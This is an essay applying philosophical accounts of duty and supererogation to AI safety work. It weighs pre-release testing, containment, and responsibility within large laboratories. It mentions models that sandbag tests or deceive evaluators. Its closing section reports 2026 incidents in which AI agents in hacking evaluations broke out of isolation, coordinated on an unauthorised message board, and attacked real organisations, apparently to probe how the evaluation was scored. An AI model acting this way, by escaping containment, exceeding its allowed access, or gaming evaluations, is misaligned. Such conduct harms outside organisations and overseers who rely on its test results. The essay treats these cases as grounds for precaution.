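# Duty and Supererogation in AI Safety: What Researchers Must Do and What Is Optional

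## What is the difference between a duty and an act beyond duty?

A duty, or obligation, is an act that is wrong to omit without an adequate justification. Repaying a debt is an example. A supererogatory act is morally good but goes beyond duty, so omitting it is not wrong. Most people would count giving a kidney to a stranger as supererogatory. The distinction matters in artificial intelligence (AI) because the people who build AI systems can do many things to reduce the harm those systems may cause, from testing a product before its release to resigning in protest, and it is often unclear which of these they owe to others and which they may decline. Others can fairly blame a researcher for neglecting a duty, but not for omitting an act beyond duty, though they can admire or encourage such an act.

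David Heyd traces the history of supererogation, the idea of acts beyond duty, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002, revised 2024). The word comes from the Latin for paying out more than is due, and first appears in the Latin version of the parable of the Good Samaritan. Catholic theologians separated precepts, which bind everyone, from counsels, which point a few people towards perfection. Luther and Calvin rejected this scheme because they believed no one, not even a saint, does all that God requires, let alone more. Interest in the subject faded after the Reformation, and secular philosophers began to study it seriously only in 1958.

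### The soldier and the grenade

In 1958 the British philosopher J. O. Urmson published "Saints and Heroes", which argued against sorting every act into one of three classes: obligatory, permitted in the sense of morally indifferent, and forbidden. His best-known case is a soldier who throws himself on a live grenade to save the men around him. The act is plainly not forbidden, and it is not obligatory, since a soldier who stays where he is does not wrong his comrades. That leaves the class of indifferent acts, which would group the sacrifice with trivial choices. Urmson concluded that the scheme lacked a class for acts that are good to do but not wrong to omit.

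Chopra (1963), in *Professor Urmson on 'Saints and Heroes'*, replied that the old scheme was defensible and that Urmson had stated it in a needlessly implausible form. One can stretch "permitted" to cover everything that is neither obligatory nor forbidden, including the soldier's act. But this puts his act in the same class as the bootlaces, and the classification no longer reflects the moral difference between them. In 1988 Urmson criticised his own revision for a different reason. He complained that he had only replaced an over-simple division into three with "a new over-simple tetrachotomy", because heroism, chivalry and ordinary considerateness are too different to belong in one class. He still held that nobody had a duty to perform the heroic acts.

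Acts in the fourth class can be described as good to do, but not wrong not to do. This formula, which Heyd mentions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mixes the vocabulary of good and bad with that of right and wrong, and it works better than two alternatives. "Good to do but not bad not to do" doesn't quite fit, since it is very bad if the grenade kills four people, even though nobody did wrong by failing to smother it. "Praiseworthy to do but not blameworthy not to do" is mainly a judgement of the person, and people earn praise for hard duties too.

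Even this definition is too broad, as Fritts and Miller (2020) point out in *Must we be perfect?*. Suppose someone has a duty to give money to the most effective charity but gives it to a mediocre one instead. The gift does some good and is not what duty required, but it falls short of duty. So a supererogatory act must also be better than something else the person could permissibly have done.

### Imperfect duties, favours and duties that nobody enforces

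Several things are easily confused with supererogation, the most important being the imperfect duty, an idea from Immanuel Kant. A perfect duty specifies what one must do, such as repaying a particular sum to a particular person. An imperfect duty requires one to pursue an end, such as helping others, but leaves open when, how and how much. Someone with a duty of charity may turn down one appeal, so each gift looks optional, but a person who never gives anything has done wrong.

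In 1971, Thomas Hill tried to base a Kantian account of supererogation on this latitude. Roughly, he proposed that an act is supererogatory if a principle of imperfect duty commends it, no stricter duty requires or forbids it, the agent has other options, and the agent acts from a sense of duty and has already acted on that principle often. Marcia Baron objected that this account classifies as duty what was supposed to lie beyond it. Fritts and Miller add a counterexample. Parents must feed their child, though they can usually choose exactly when, and nobody thinks that giving the child an extra apple goes beyond duty. The objection seems right, because freedom over when and how to act is different from freedom over whether to act. A researcher who may choose which safety problem to work on is not therefore free to ignore them all.

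Some philosophers reserve the word "supererogatory" for the acts of saints and heroes, because people expect small favours of one another, whereas nobody expects a soldier to die. Others count a favour such as a lift to the airport as a minor case. The disagreement matters little, because on both views declining the favour is not wrong. Calling an act a favour when it was owed is a more harmful mistake.

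Some duties are not enforced. Some contract theorists, who derive moral principles from what people would agree to, have described supererogatory acts as requirements that a society chooses not to enforce because punishment would do more harm than good. On their account, failing to perform such an act is still wrong, so the act is a duty without a penalty. Fritts and Miller give the example of a parent who can give up parental rights without threat of sanction but may still act wrongly in doing so. The absence of a law against a careless act in a laboratory is therefore weak evidence that the act is permissible.

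A duty can also be pro tanto, meaning that it holds unless a weightier moral consideration overrides it. Horgan and Timmons (2010) imagine a man on his way to an appointment who stops to help a driver who has run out of petrol. He had a duty to be on time, so he needs a justification for being late, and helping the driver provides one. Another of their characters, Olivia, thinks of inviting a widowed neighbour to a baseball game but doesn't. If her husband asks why, she can say she didn't feel like it, and she owes nobody a better reason. As a rough test, a person needs a justification, or at least an excuse, for failing to do her duty, but not for leaving out a supererogatory act.

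### If an act is best, how can it be optional?

Many philosophers have found the whole category suspicious. Their puzzle, the paradox of supererogation, goes like this when applied to the soldier:

1. Of all the things the soldier can do, smothering the grenade is morally best.
2. If an act is morally best, there is more reason to do it than to do anything else.
3. If there is more reason to do an act than to do anything else, the act is obligatory.
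4. So smothering the grenade is obligatory.

But a supererogatory act is by definition not obligatory, so either the soldier's sacrifice was his duty or one of the premises is false. Muñoz, in *Three Paradoxes of Supererogation*, calls the third premise the More Reason Principle and admits that it is hard to resist, since it is strange for morality to permit the worse of two choices. Philosophers use the term "good-ought tie-up" for the general idea that the best act is always a duty.

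Heyd sorts the responses into three families: denial that any act is supererogatory, qualified acceptance and full acceptance.

Those who deny supererogation accept that the best act is always a duty. Utilitarians do so because they define the right act as the one that produces the most good, and many Kantians do so because they find moral worth only in acts done from duty. Fritts and Miller defend the denial without relying on either theory. They argue that none of the major moral theories has a natural place for supererogation, so belief in it rests on intuition, and that this intuition is unreliable. Psychologists have found that people overrate their own goodness, and even that they behave worse after merely imagining themselves behaving well. If duty stops short of the best act, where does it stop, and how would anyone know? On Fritts and Miller's view, a person who fails to do the best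 act has failed in a duty, but ignorance, inability or the difficulty of the act may free him from blame.

Some heroes seem to agree with those who deny that any act goes beyond duty. Horgan and Timmons cite an interview with Magda Trocmé, who helped to hide Jews from the Nazis in the French village of Le Chambon. She and her neighbours brushed off praise, insisting that they had done what had to be done. Heyd attributes such responses to modesty. He suspects that such people would probably say no if asked whether everyone in their position had to do the same.

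The case for denying that acts can go beyond duty is weaker than it looks. Evidence that people flatter themselves shows that they meet their duties less often than they think, but not how far those duties extend. The line between duty and what lies beyond it is hard to place, but many genuine distinctions have blurred edges. The good-ought tie-up depends on conflating two uses of "ought". Heyd contrasts telling a friend that she ought to see the Caravaggio exhibition, which is advice, with telling her that she ought to attend the next faculty meeting, which may be an instruction. Even if the best act ought to be done in the advisory sense, it need not be anyone's duty. Denial also faces the demandingness objection, which holds that a morality without options requires too much of people. This objection applies most directly to career choices.

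Philosophers who accept supererogation with a qualification hold that people generally ought to do what is good, but that something can exempt them. John Rawls held that supererogatory acts would normally be duties were it not for the loss or risk to the agent. Joseph Raz held that a person may have a conclusive reason to act and also a second-order permission not to act on it. These accounts fit the grenade case well but fit small kindnesses badly, because Olivia's phone call involves no great hardship that could exempt her from making it.

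Full acceptance, Heyd's own position, does away with exemptions. He asks the reader to imagine a world in which every good act is obligatory and everybody finds duty easy. People there would lack the liberty to give what they do not owe, which Heyd thinks is part of what makes a gift or an act of forgiveness valuable. His view has a practical weakness, because it explains why some acts should lie beyond duty but gives no criterion for identifying them. He also concedes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that there is no decisive argument for choosing among the three families of views.

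The three families of views differ less in practice than they appear to. Someone who denies that any act goes beyond duty, but excuses the terrified soldier, will not blame him, and neither will defenders of the other two views. They disagree about a person who has no excuse and simply prefers not to do the best thing. Fritts and Miller must say that she acts wrongly, whereas Heyd can say that she was free to decline.

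### Reasons that do not require

The most developed replies to the paradox challenge the steps from "best" to "obligatory". A simple way to do so is satisficing, the view that morality requires only an act that is good enough. Dreier (2004), in *Why Ethical Satisficing Makes Sense and Rational Satisficing Doesn't*, warns that satisficing risks making no sense unless we can say what is good independently of what people should aim at. If "good" just means "what to aim at", aiming below the best looks like a mistake.

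Muñoz illustrates a more concrete difficulty with a case from the philosopher Joe Horton. A building is collapsing on two people. A passer-by can do nothing, sacrifice both arms to hold open a gap through which one person escapes, or suffer exactly the same injury to hold open a wider gap and save both. Doing nothing seems permissible, while saving one and leaving the other to die for no reason seems wrong. But saving one is better than saving nobody, so if doing nothing meets a baseline of "good enough", saving only one must meet it too.

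Horgan and Timmons, and Dreier on Muñoz's reading, say instead that some moral reasons commend an act without requiring it. For Horgan and Timmons, such a reason gives the act merit but leaves the agent free not to do it. If so, the third premise fails, because the reasons for Olivia's invitation may be the strongest ones and still not require it. The standard objection is that this reply permits too much. If reasons to help only commend helping, a bystander may let a person die even when he could save them with almost no sacrifice. Hardly anyone believes that, so at least some reasons to help must be able to require it.

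Douglas Portmore, in his work up to 2011, argued instead that non-moral reasons can stop moral reasons from producing a duty. A person has moral reasons to help a community in an epidemic, and non-moral reasons to stay at home, such as her health and the projects she cares about. On this account the second premise fails, because the morally best act need not be the one with the most reason behind it overall. Critics reply that not every supererogatory act is irrational, and that something is wrong with a moral theory that recommends acting irrationally. If some supererogatory acts are rational, Portmore needs another explanation of why those acts are optional.

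Muñoz keeps a single kind of reason and adds what he calls prerogatives, which can justify an act but never count in favour of it. He proposes that an act is obligatory only if the reasons for it outweigh the combined reasons and prerogatives for each alternative. He gives illustrative numbers for the question of the two arms.

| Option | Reasons | Prerogatives | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 10 | Permissible |
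| Save one | 5 | 0 | Wrong |
| Save two | 10 | 0 | Permissible, and best |

Doing nothing is permissible even though the passer-by could save two, because 1 plus 10 is more than 10. Saving only one is not permissible, because 5 is less than 10 and the injury, which is the same either way, cannot justify saving one instead of two. The numbers are not measurements, but they show that the intuitions are consistent, since a wrong act (saving one) can be better than a permissible one (doing nothing). They also illustrate a conditional obligation, a duty that binds only if one chooses to do something optional. Here, the passer-by does not have to give up his arms, but if he does, he must save both people.

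This seems the most promising answer to the paradox, but it raises the hard question of which prerogatives people have and how much weight each carries. A right not to lose one's arms is an easy case. Muñoz is also willing to derive prerogatives from property rights, so a company might claim one over its money. It is far from obvious that this claim could carry much weight against the safety of strangers whom the company itself puts at risk.

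### Is it the cost that makes an act optional?

The examples of the arms, the grenade and the epidemic all suggest that an act is optional because it requires a great sacrifice from the agent. Benn (2017), in *Supererogation, Optionality and Cost*, agrees that sacrifice is central but thinks that most philosophers have misunderstood its role.

Benn starts from acts that fulfil a duty and exceed it at the same time. For example, a teacher who must comment on a student's essay might write far fuller and better comments than the job requires. It would be silly to divide the comments into those she owed and those she gave freely, because the whole act both fulfils her duty and exceeds it. Benn therefore looks at all the permissible acts open to a person and calls the least burdensome one the bare minimum. An act is optional, in the sense that matters for supererogation, if it is permissible and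 burdens the agent more than the bare minimum would, or risks doing so. To be supererogatory it must also be morally good, so a treasure hunter's act of braving the jungle out of greed does not qualify.

The cost is measured against the agent's other permissible options and can be tiny. Someone who finds £20 with no obvious owner and gives £10 of it to charity ends up richer than before, but poorer than if he had permissibly kept it all. Benn can therefore count small gifts as supererogatory, as well as kidney donations, but not acts that carry no extra cost. Horgan and Timmons offer a counterexample in which Olivia, who is going to the game anyway, gives a spare ticket to her neighbour. Benn replies with a version in which Olivia has found a ticket she cannot use and is standing between the neighbour and a litter bin, so giving it away is as easy as throwing it away. Benn says that handing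 it over may show a kind heart, but is no more beyond duty than repaying a loan in coins instead of notes. Some readers will find this hard to accept. Benn also has to leave the pleasure of doing good out of the calculation, since otherwise a person who enjoys working in a soup kitchen could not go beyond duty by working there.

An act's burden on the agent only partly determines whether it is optional. Benn's definition takes the set of permissible acts as given and separates the bare minimum from what exceeds it, and she says outright that duty itself may be extremely demanding. Rawls and Portmore do use the burden to decide which acts are permissible, but even on their views it has to be weighed against the reasons on the other side. A laboratory therefore can't show that skipping a safety test was permissible just by showing that the test is expensive. If some testing is a duty, the laboratory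 may still test more thoroughly than it must, like the teacher with the essay, so that one programme of work fulfils a duty and goes beyond it.

Whether an act is a duty depends on the agent's role as well as the sacrifice involved. Heyd observes that firefighters who enter a burning house can say with some justification that it is their job, but a bystander who runs in beside them at the same risk cannot.

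### Responsible development and seven safety efforts

Writers on AI had drawn a similar line without using the word "supererogation". *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three were at OpenAI, defines responsible development as taking steps to ensure that AI systems have "an acceptably low risk" of harming users or society and, "ideally", to make them more likely to benefit society. The steps it lists are testing a system's safety and security during development, assessing its social effects before release, and being willing both to abandon research that fails a high standard of safety and to delay a release until the developer has established that the system poses no risk to consumers or the public.

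The word "ideally" makes the added benefit optional. A developer who keeps the risk low counts as responsible even without adding any special benefit, and great benefits do not make up for an intolerable risk. Askell and colleagues specify that the risks must be at levels most people would consider tolerable given their severity, and that the evidence behind the estimates must also be acceptable. The risk of irreversible catastrophe must therefore generally be very low. Their definition is a useful starting point, but it describes responsible conduct without arguing that anyone has a duty to follow it. It also depends on what most people would tolerate, and people may tolerate a risk they have not understood.

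Whether an institution can go beyond duty depends on how supererogation is defined. Heyd's definition requires an altruistic intention, so he doubts that governments and other impersonal institutions can perform such acts. On his view, a company could hardly go beyond duty, though its employees could. On the plainer definition, a supererogatory act is one that is good to do but not wrong to omit, so a laboratory can do more than it owes whatever its motives.

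Seven efforts, some open to laboratories and some to individual researchers, put the distinction to work:

- A frontier laboratory, one that trains the most capable AI models of its time, tests a new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it.
- A researcher whose experiment could do damage if it went wrong contains it, for instance by cutting off an AI agent's access to outside networks.
- A researcher gives up capability research, whose main aim is to make AI systems able to do more, and moves into safety research.
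- A laboratory keeps a safety pledge, such as a promise in its safety framework (its published policy on which risks it tests for and how it will respond to them), after the pledge has become inconvenient.
- An employee who learns of a danger that the employer has hidden reports it, if necessary by whistleblowing, which means going outside the normal chain of command.
- A researcher resigns from a laboratory because its work has become, in his or her judgement, too dangerous to assist.
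- A laboratory delays the release of a model over doubts about its safety while its rivals press on with theirs.

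## What care does a researcher owe to people the work may harm?

A driver must keep her brakes in working order, and she wrongs other road users if she doesn't. Hardly anyone thinks she must also repair strangers' brakes, although that would prevent accidents too. Testing a model before release or containing a risky experiment is like checking one's own brakes, because it guards against harm that one's own activity may cause. Lawyers and philosophers call the duty to take such reasonable precautions a duty of care.

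### Harming people and failing to help them

Statements of scientists' duties focus on harm from the scientist's own work. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* reproduces five biosecurity principles issued in 2005 by the InterAcademy Panel, an international body of science academies. Under the first, scientists must do no harm and should always consider the "reasonably foreseeable consequences" of their own activities. McGinn (2023), in *Reflections on Ethics*, gives employed scientists and engineers four basic responsibilities, none of which is to prevent harm in general. They are to avoid causing harm through their work, prevent harm from occurring through it, alert people whom it puts at risk, and serve their employer or client.

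There are good reasons to emphasize avoiding harm over helping. Someone who creates a risk has chosen the activity and usually profits from it, while the people exposed to the risk may have done neither. If a flood ruins one family's house and a careless builder undermines another's, both families need help equally badly, but only the second has a complaint against the builder. It is also possible to avoid harming anyone, if necessary by giving up the activity, whereas nobody can help everyone, so a duty to help is usually an imperfect one.

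In 1975 the philosopher James Rachels attacked the idea that harming is in itself worse than failing to help. He described two men who each stand to inherit money if a young cousin dies. One drowns the boy in the bath. The other arrives with the same plan, sees the boy slip and hit his head, and stands by while he drowns. The second man seems as wicked as the first, though he only failed to help. Rachels was right about the two men, but the second could have saved the boy with almost no effort. His guilt shows that an easy rescue can be a duty, but it doesn't show that people must sacrifice as much to help strangers as to avoid injuring them. A factory owner may have to give up half a year's profit to stop his own plant leaking poison, but few people would demand that he give up as much to stop a leak at somebody else's.

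Many harms people fear from AI fall between these cases. For example, a laboratory might release a model that a criminal then uses to write malicious software. The criminal is the main wrongdoer, but the laboratory supplied the means. McGinn's fuller statement of the first responsibility covers contributing to harm as well as causing it. Biologists have debated this kind of case for longer than AI researchers.

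### When must scientists guard against misuse?

Dual-use research is work that people can use for good or for harm, a description that fits nearly everything. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, point out that kitchen knives are necessary household tools but are also used in at least half of knife crimes. They suggest reserving the term for technologies with a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm through malevolent or negligent use. The term would then cover a model that can plan a cyberattack but not one that sorts holiday photographs.

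In *Taking due care* (2008), Frida Kuhlau and colleagues examined six obligations that others had proposed for life scientists after fears of bioterrorism grew: to prevent bioterrorism, to help respond to it, to consider the harmful implications of one's research, to withhold sensitive information, to limit access to dangerous material, and to report worrying activities. They rejected the first two as beyond scientists' responsibility. They found it more reasonable to require scientists to consider the implications of their own research, protect access to sensitive material and knowledge, and report activities of concern. The Ethics Blog's summary of Kuhlau's later doctoral thesis adds that scientists should be ready to limit the spread of results occasionally.

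The obligations that survive have conditions attached, and each condition has a counterpart in AI.

*The harm must fall within the scientist's professional responsibility.* Catching terrorists is the job of the police and security services, not scientists. Likewise, an AI researcher has no general duty to stop online fraud, but she does have a duty to consider whether a voice-cloning system she is about to publish will make fraud much easier.

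Scientists have a duty to prevent harm from their work only if they can do something about it. Kuhlau stresses this condition in Uppsala University's *Scientists have a responsibility for research that can be used to harm* (2013), and calls on the scientific community to build ethical competence and encourage discussion. An engineer who runs an experiment can usually check which networks it can reach. A junior researcher can't block a model's release, but she can report her findings to the people who decide. A laboratory that keeps its staff too ignorant or powerless to act still has the duty, because it could give them the knowledge and power they lack.

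*The harm must be foreseeable.* Ekeli, writing about risks to future generations, holds that people are morally responsible for such harm only if it is foreseeable. This condition excuses a researcher for a freak accident, but not for failing to think about accidents at all. In Upworthy Science's *Who's Responsible If a Scientist's Work Is Used for Harm?*, the philosopher Heather Douglas calls it negligent not to think about plausible side effects and reckless to recognise them and do nothing.

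Foreseeable harm includes harm from other people's mistakes. In *Responsibility and Creativity in Engineering*, Whitbeck argues that car makers must design for collisions because they can expect them, even though they don't intend them. She extends the point to common misuse, such as children playing in clothes dryers, and to maintenance shortcuts that a design makes tempting. Dent (2018), in *Ethical Considerations for AI Researchers*, gives the example of a driver who died in 2016 while using a Tesla's driver-assistance system in conditions it was not designed for. One American agency found no safety defect, but a second concluded that the automatic controls had played a major role because the car had let the driver use them in those conditions. AI researchers have also been warned about deliberate misuse. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) urged them to contact the relevant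 people whenever they could foresee harmful applications.

The condition that the harm must be highly probable is too strict for AI. Nobody would excuse an airline for skipping an engine inspection because engines rarely fail, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a million people calls for precautions. Kuhlau and colleagues later proposed instead that the scientific community must adopt precautionary measures whenever there is "serious and credible concern" that legitimate research threatens human health or security (quoted in Selgelid 2016, *Gain-of-Function Research*). Credible concern is the better test because it lets a severe harm count even when it is unlikely.

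Kuhlau and colleagues also insist that the reasonable obligations are not unconditional. These obligations are therefore best understood as pro tanto duties, which other considerations can outweigh. For example, a precaution might destroy benefits greater than the harm it prevents, or someone else might be able to prevent the same harm far more easily.

### How much care is enough?

Nobody can take every possible precaution. The best-known attempt to say how much is enough comes from an American court case about a barge. In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbour, collided with a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. The man whose job was to look after the barge had been ashore for 21 hours. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner shared the blame for leaving it unattended. He reasoned that the answer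 depended on three quantities: the probability *P* that the barge would break away, the size *L* of the resulting loss, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. The owner was negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*,

that is, if the precaution cost less than the probability of harm times its size. Hand concluded that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, given how busy the harbour was.

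Hand's formula is a rule for deciding who pays damages, but it also works as a first approximation to a moral duty. Writers on dual-use research use a similar rule. *Dual-use decision making* quotes the ethicists Miller and Selgelid, who measure the danger of a research programme roughly by multiplying the probability of a bad outcome by how bad it would be. Dent makes the same point informally when he says that the size or severity of the possible harm can justify the burden of extra scrutiny.

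Suppose a laboratory is about to release a model, and its staff estimate a 3 per cent chance that it has a hidden hacking ability. If the ability exists, criminals will use it to do $500 million of damage. A standard test costs $2 million, including the delay, and has a 60 per cent chance of revealing the ability if it exists. A second, more elaborate test costs $12 million and would reveal it in half of the cases that the first one misses. The laboratory would fix whatever it found, at negligible cost. To apply Hand's formula correctly, the laboratory must count only the risk that each test removes, since no test removes all of it.

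| Precaution | Cost | Probability of harm | Average harm prevented | Verdict |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Standard test | $2 million | falls from 3% to 1.2% | $9 million | Duty |
| Elaborate test | $12 million | falls from 1.2% to 0.6% | $3 million | Optional |

The standard test is a duty even if the staff have badly overestimated the danger, because it would be worth its cost at any initial probability above about 0.7 per cent. The elaborate test goes beyond what the formula requires, like the fuller comments of Benn's teacher. A laboratory could not defend itself by pointing out that its competitors skip the standard test, because Hand had already held in *T.J. Hooper* (1932) that a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care.

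### Where the formula breaks down

The example works because its numbers are moderate and the staff have some basis for them. If the danger is instead a model that escapes human control and kills everyone, estimates of the probability might range from one in a million to one in a hundred, and no experiment could settle the matter. With eight billion people alive, that range means between 8,000 and 80 million expected deaths. The laboratory's duty would then vary ten-thousandfold depending on whose guess it used, and a laboratory that wants to release its model has a motive to choose the low one.

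Salloch (2018), in *The dual use of research ethics committees*, distinguishes risk, where evidence supports a numerical probability, from uncertainty, where it doesn't. *Taking Stock of Security Concerns Related to Synthetic Biology* raises a similar problem in dual-use biology, where scientists often lack the data to compare a single experiment's risks and benefits convincingly.

Even with a reliable probability, negligence law would be hard to apply because it assumes that someone will survive to receive compensation and that the wrongdoer can afford to pay it. A laboratory cannot compensate humanity for its extinction, or even insure itself against a disaster that kills a few million people. Hand's formula also weighs costs and benefits regardless of who gains and who loses, so if a company spends $10 million to prevent a slightly smaller expected loss to strangers, the spending looks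 like a mistake.

Many people turn to the precautionary principle, a family of rules that require protective measures before anyone has proved that a danger is real. Selgelid reports that the philosopher Steve Clarke is sceptical, asking why cost-benefit analysis needs this supplement when it can already count a plausible serious risk as a cost. His question has force when the costs and probabilities are roughly known. But when they are very uncertain, the results of the analysis depend on guesses, and people still need a rule for acting without good evidence. *Taking Stock* explains that the precautionary principle in effect requires scientists to show that they should carry out the research and are doing so responsibly. This seems fair for AI, because the laboratories create the danger and have the best access to the evidence. Salloch warns that people who apply the principle rigidly and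 on its own will tend to favour restriction whatever the evidence, and she recommends combining it with cost-benefit analysis.

### Risking everyone's lives without asking them

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, begins by imagining you in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge starts to lift ahead. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. You would refuse. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5, and notes three differences. The taxi passengers know the probability of disaster, while nobody has a reliable estimate for AI. Far more is at stake with AI, since the model may do a great deal of good but puts eight billion lives at risk. And the driver asks his passengers, whereas Altman has asked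 almost nobody. Häggström thinks all three differences strengthen Altman's obligation to hold back.

Häggström accepts very small risks of catastrophe. He points out that even crossing a street has some minute chance of setting off a global catastrophe, and says that a one in 10³⁰ chance of GPT-5 ending civilisation would not trouble him. A one in a million chance would mean 8,000 expected deaths, a figure he takes seriously but won't treat as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses leads to notorious paradoxes. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed that each person choose a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of human extinction they would accept in exchange for advanced AI, and put his own at 2 per cent. Häggström objects to applying such a number to a single release. If every release carried an independent 2 per cent risk, humanity would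 be more likely extinct than alive after 35 of them. A laboratory therefore can't defend a release just by saying that it adds little risk.

Doctors must obtain each patient's informed consent, but Häggström points out that no large engineering project could go ahead if every person on Earth could veto it. He concludes that laboratories instead need democratic consent from a well-informed public, which they lack. This standard is more plausible than individual consent, but it is unclear which public would have to consent. The voters of one country can't consent for the rest of the world, and people who are not yet born can't vote. *Climate Change and Professional Responsibility* raises the same problem for engineers and compares it with medical research on people who cannot give or refuse consent. Doctors may not treat a benefit to other people as sufficient reason to put such patients at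 risk.

The main reply to Häggström is that caution also harms people. Better AI might cure diseases or protect humanity from other disasters, and people it would have saved will die if it arrives late. Aaronson accepts his 2 per cent for this kind of reason. *Dual-Use Research Debates and Public Health* similarly argues that both promoting and preventing research in biology can do harm. The reply is stronger than it may look, because the people at risk from AI also stand to benefit from it, unlike research subjects injured for the sake of others.

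The benefits lost by delaying a useful model matter, but usually less than the risk. A laboratory that delays a useful model fails to help people, while one that releases a dangerous model harms them, and a duty to help is harder to establish than a duty not to harm. Delay also only postpones most of the benefits, whereas extinction is permanent. The argument from benefits is strongest against precautions that would take years and remove little risk, and it gives little reason to skip a test that takes weeks.

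Häggström's own estimate of the extinction risk, a double-digit percentage, is very controversial, and he only sketches the case for it. But for his conclusion, it is enough that the danger is credible and that the developers have not shown it to be small. He cites two cases in which developers went ahead anyway. In a 1946 report, physicists of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, judged it very unlikely that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, but called further work "highly desirable". The first test had already taken place in July 1945. In 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, reporting that it was probably not yet capable of replicating itself and gathering resources but that more research was needed.

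### Does a laboratory have to test before release?

A frontier laboratory that releases a new model without testing it for dangerous abilities breaches a duty, even if no law requires the test. The harm would come through the laboratory's own product. Laboratories clearly foresee this harm. The first version of OpenAI's safety framework, published in 2023, provided for tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, help build weapons of mass destruction, manipulate people and act autonomously, and Häggström notes that OpenAI's main competitors have similar frameworks. Before release, only the laboratory can run the tests or let others run them. The burden of testing is small compared with the plausible harm, even on a low estimate of its probability.

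How much testing this requires depends on the model. A student who publishes a small model with no capabilities beyond those of older models doesn't have to hire biologists to examine it. A laboratory with the most capable model in the world has no record of similar models to rely on, so it must look for dangers that nobody has yet encountered.

Häggström calls testing of this kind largely circular and, strictly speaking, useless. No finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will encounter, and since 2023 users have kept finding new abilities in models for months after release. A model that recognises a test may also deliberately perform badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Developers can trust the results only if the model is unable or disinclined to deceive them, which is one of the things they want to find out.

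Testing a model for dangerous abilities is useful even if the model may be deceptive. A model can hide an ability it has, but it can't easily fake one it lacks, so a test that finds a dangerous ability is informative, and only reassuring results are suspect. The laboratory still has to run the test, but it can't treat a pass as proof of safety. It may also have to release the model to a few users first, watch how they use it and remain able to withdraw it. If the possible harm is catastrophic and no available test could detect it, the duty of care may require the laboratory not to release the model at all.

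### Who in a large team has the duty?

Hundreds of people may work on one model. One group gathers the data, another trains the model, a third builds the test environment and an executive approves the release. If the model causes harm, each of them can truthfully say that the others were needed too. Ethicists call this the problem of many hands. *Excuses, excuses* (2025) draws on work by Dennis Thompson and Helen Nissenbaum on this problem to examine the excuses that AI developers make. It finds that developers are in a contradictory position, central to the business of AI but marginal as moral agents. Studies of developers suggest that they feel responsible for more than their assigned role but lack a strong professional community where they can discuss their choices.

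A duty to prevent harm does not shrink when more people share it, though the common excuses assume it does. If a hundred engineers could each have noticed an open network connection, each had the whole duty to mention it until someone did, because any one of them could have prevented the harm with a single message. Whitbeck distinguishes official responsibility, which comes with a job and can pass completely from one person to another, from moral responsibility, which can't. An engineer who hands the network settings to a colleague no longer has to configure them, but she still has to speak up if she sees that they are dangerous.

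Giving everyone the same burden would be just as wrong. In *The future of AI in our hands?*, Persson and Hedlund (2021) ask how society should divide responsibility for guiding AI in a good direction. They apply five principles from the climate change debate, which assign responsibility according to effectiveness, equality, desert, need or ability. The principles can give different answers, but Persson and Hedlund conclude that ability matters under all of them. They also think that responsibility must come with corresponding influence, because it makes little sense to make someone responsible for a matter she has no say in. If fairness requires people to take on more responsibility than they can manage, others must increase their ability to manage it.

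Persson and Hedlund have citizens and consumers in mind, but their conclusions apply well to a laboratory. The executives have the largest share of the duty because they can delay a release or pay for a better test. They must also give somebody the job of checking each dangerous experiment, with the access and authority to stop it. An executive who appoints a safety officer without that authority keeps the responsibility, even if it formally belongs to the officer. The engineer has a smaller share. She must do her own part competently and report the dangers she notices. Impact Ethics' *When Intent Isn't Enough* (2026) takes a similar view of dual-use research in general, calling for attention to how institutions organise and reward research as well as to what individual scientists intend.

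### The break-ins of 2026

Two sets of incidents in 2026 show what containment requires. In the first, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, was attacked between 11 and 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how OpenAI found on 20 July that its own AI agents had probably carried out the attack while taking part in an evaluation of hacking ability. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), published by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find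 out how the evaluation was scored.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April. Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that a malicious software package from one of the models had run on 15 systems.

A duty of care requires researchers to guard against foreseeable kinds of harm, even if they can't predict the exact course of events. A car designer, for example, need not know which driver will hit which lorry. Nobody could reasonably have expected researchers to predict that 700 agents would organise themselves on a message board to investigate a scoring system. But the general danger was foreseeable, because anyone who sets an agent to look for weaknesses in computer systems should expect it to find some,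 possibly in the test environment itself.

Given what they could have known in April and July, the laboratories owed three precautions. They had to verify that the agents could not reach real systems, for example by having someone who had not built the test try to break out of it. They had to monitor outgoing connections and stop the run automatically if an unexpected one appeared. They also had to keep records from which they could quickly tell what the agents had done. All three are a small burden compared with a break-in at another company, and Hand's formula gives a clear result here because the harm is familiar and limited.

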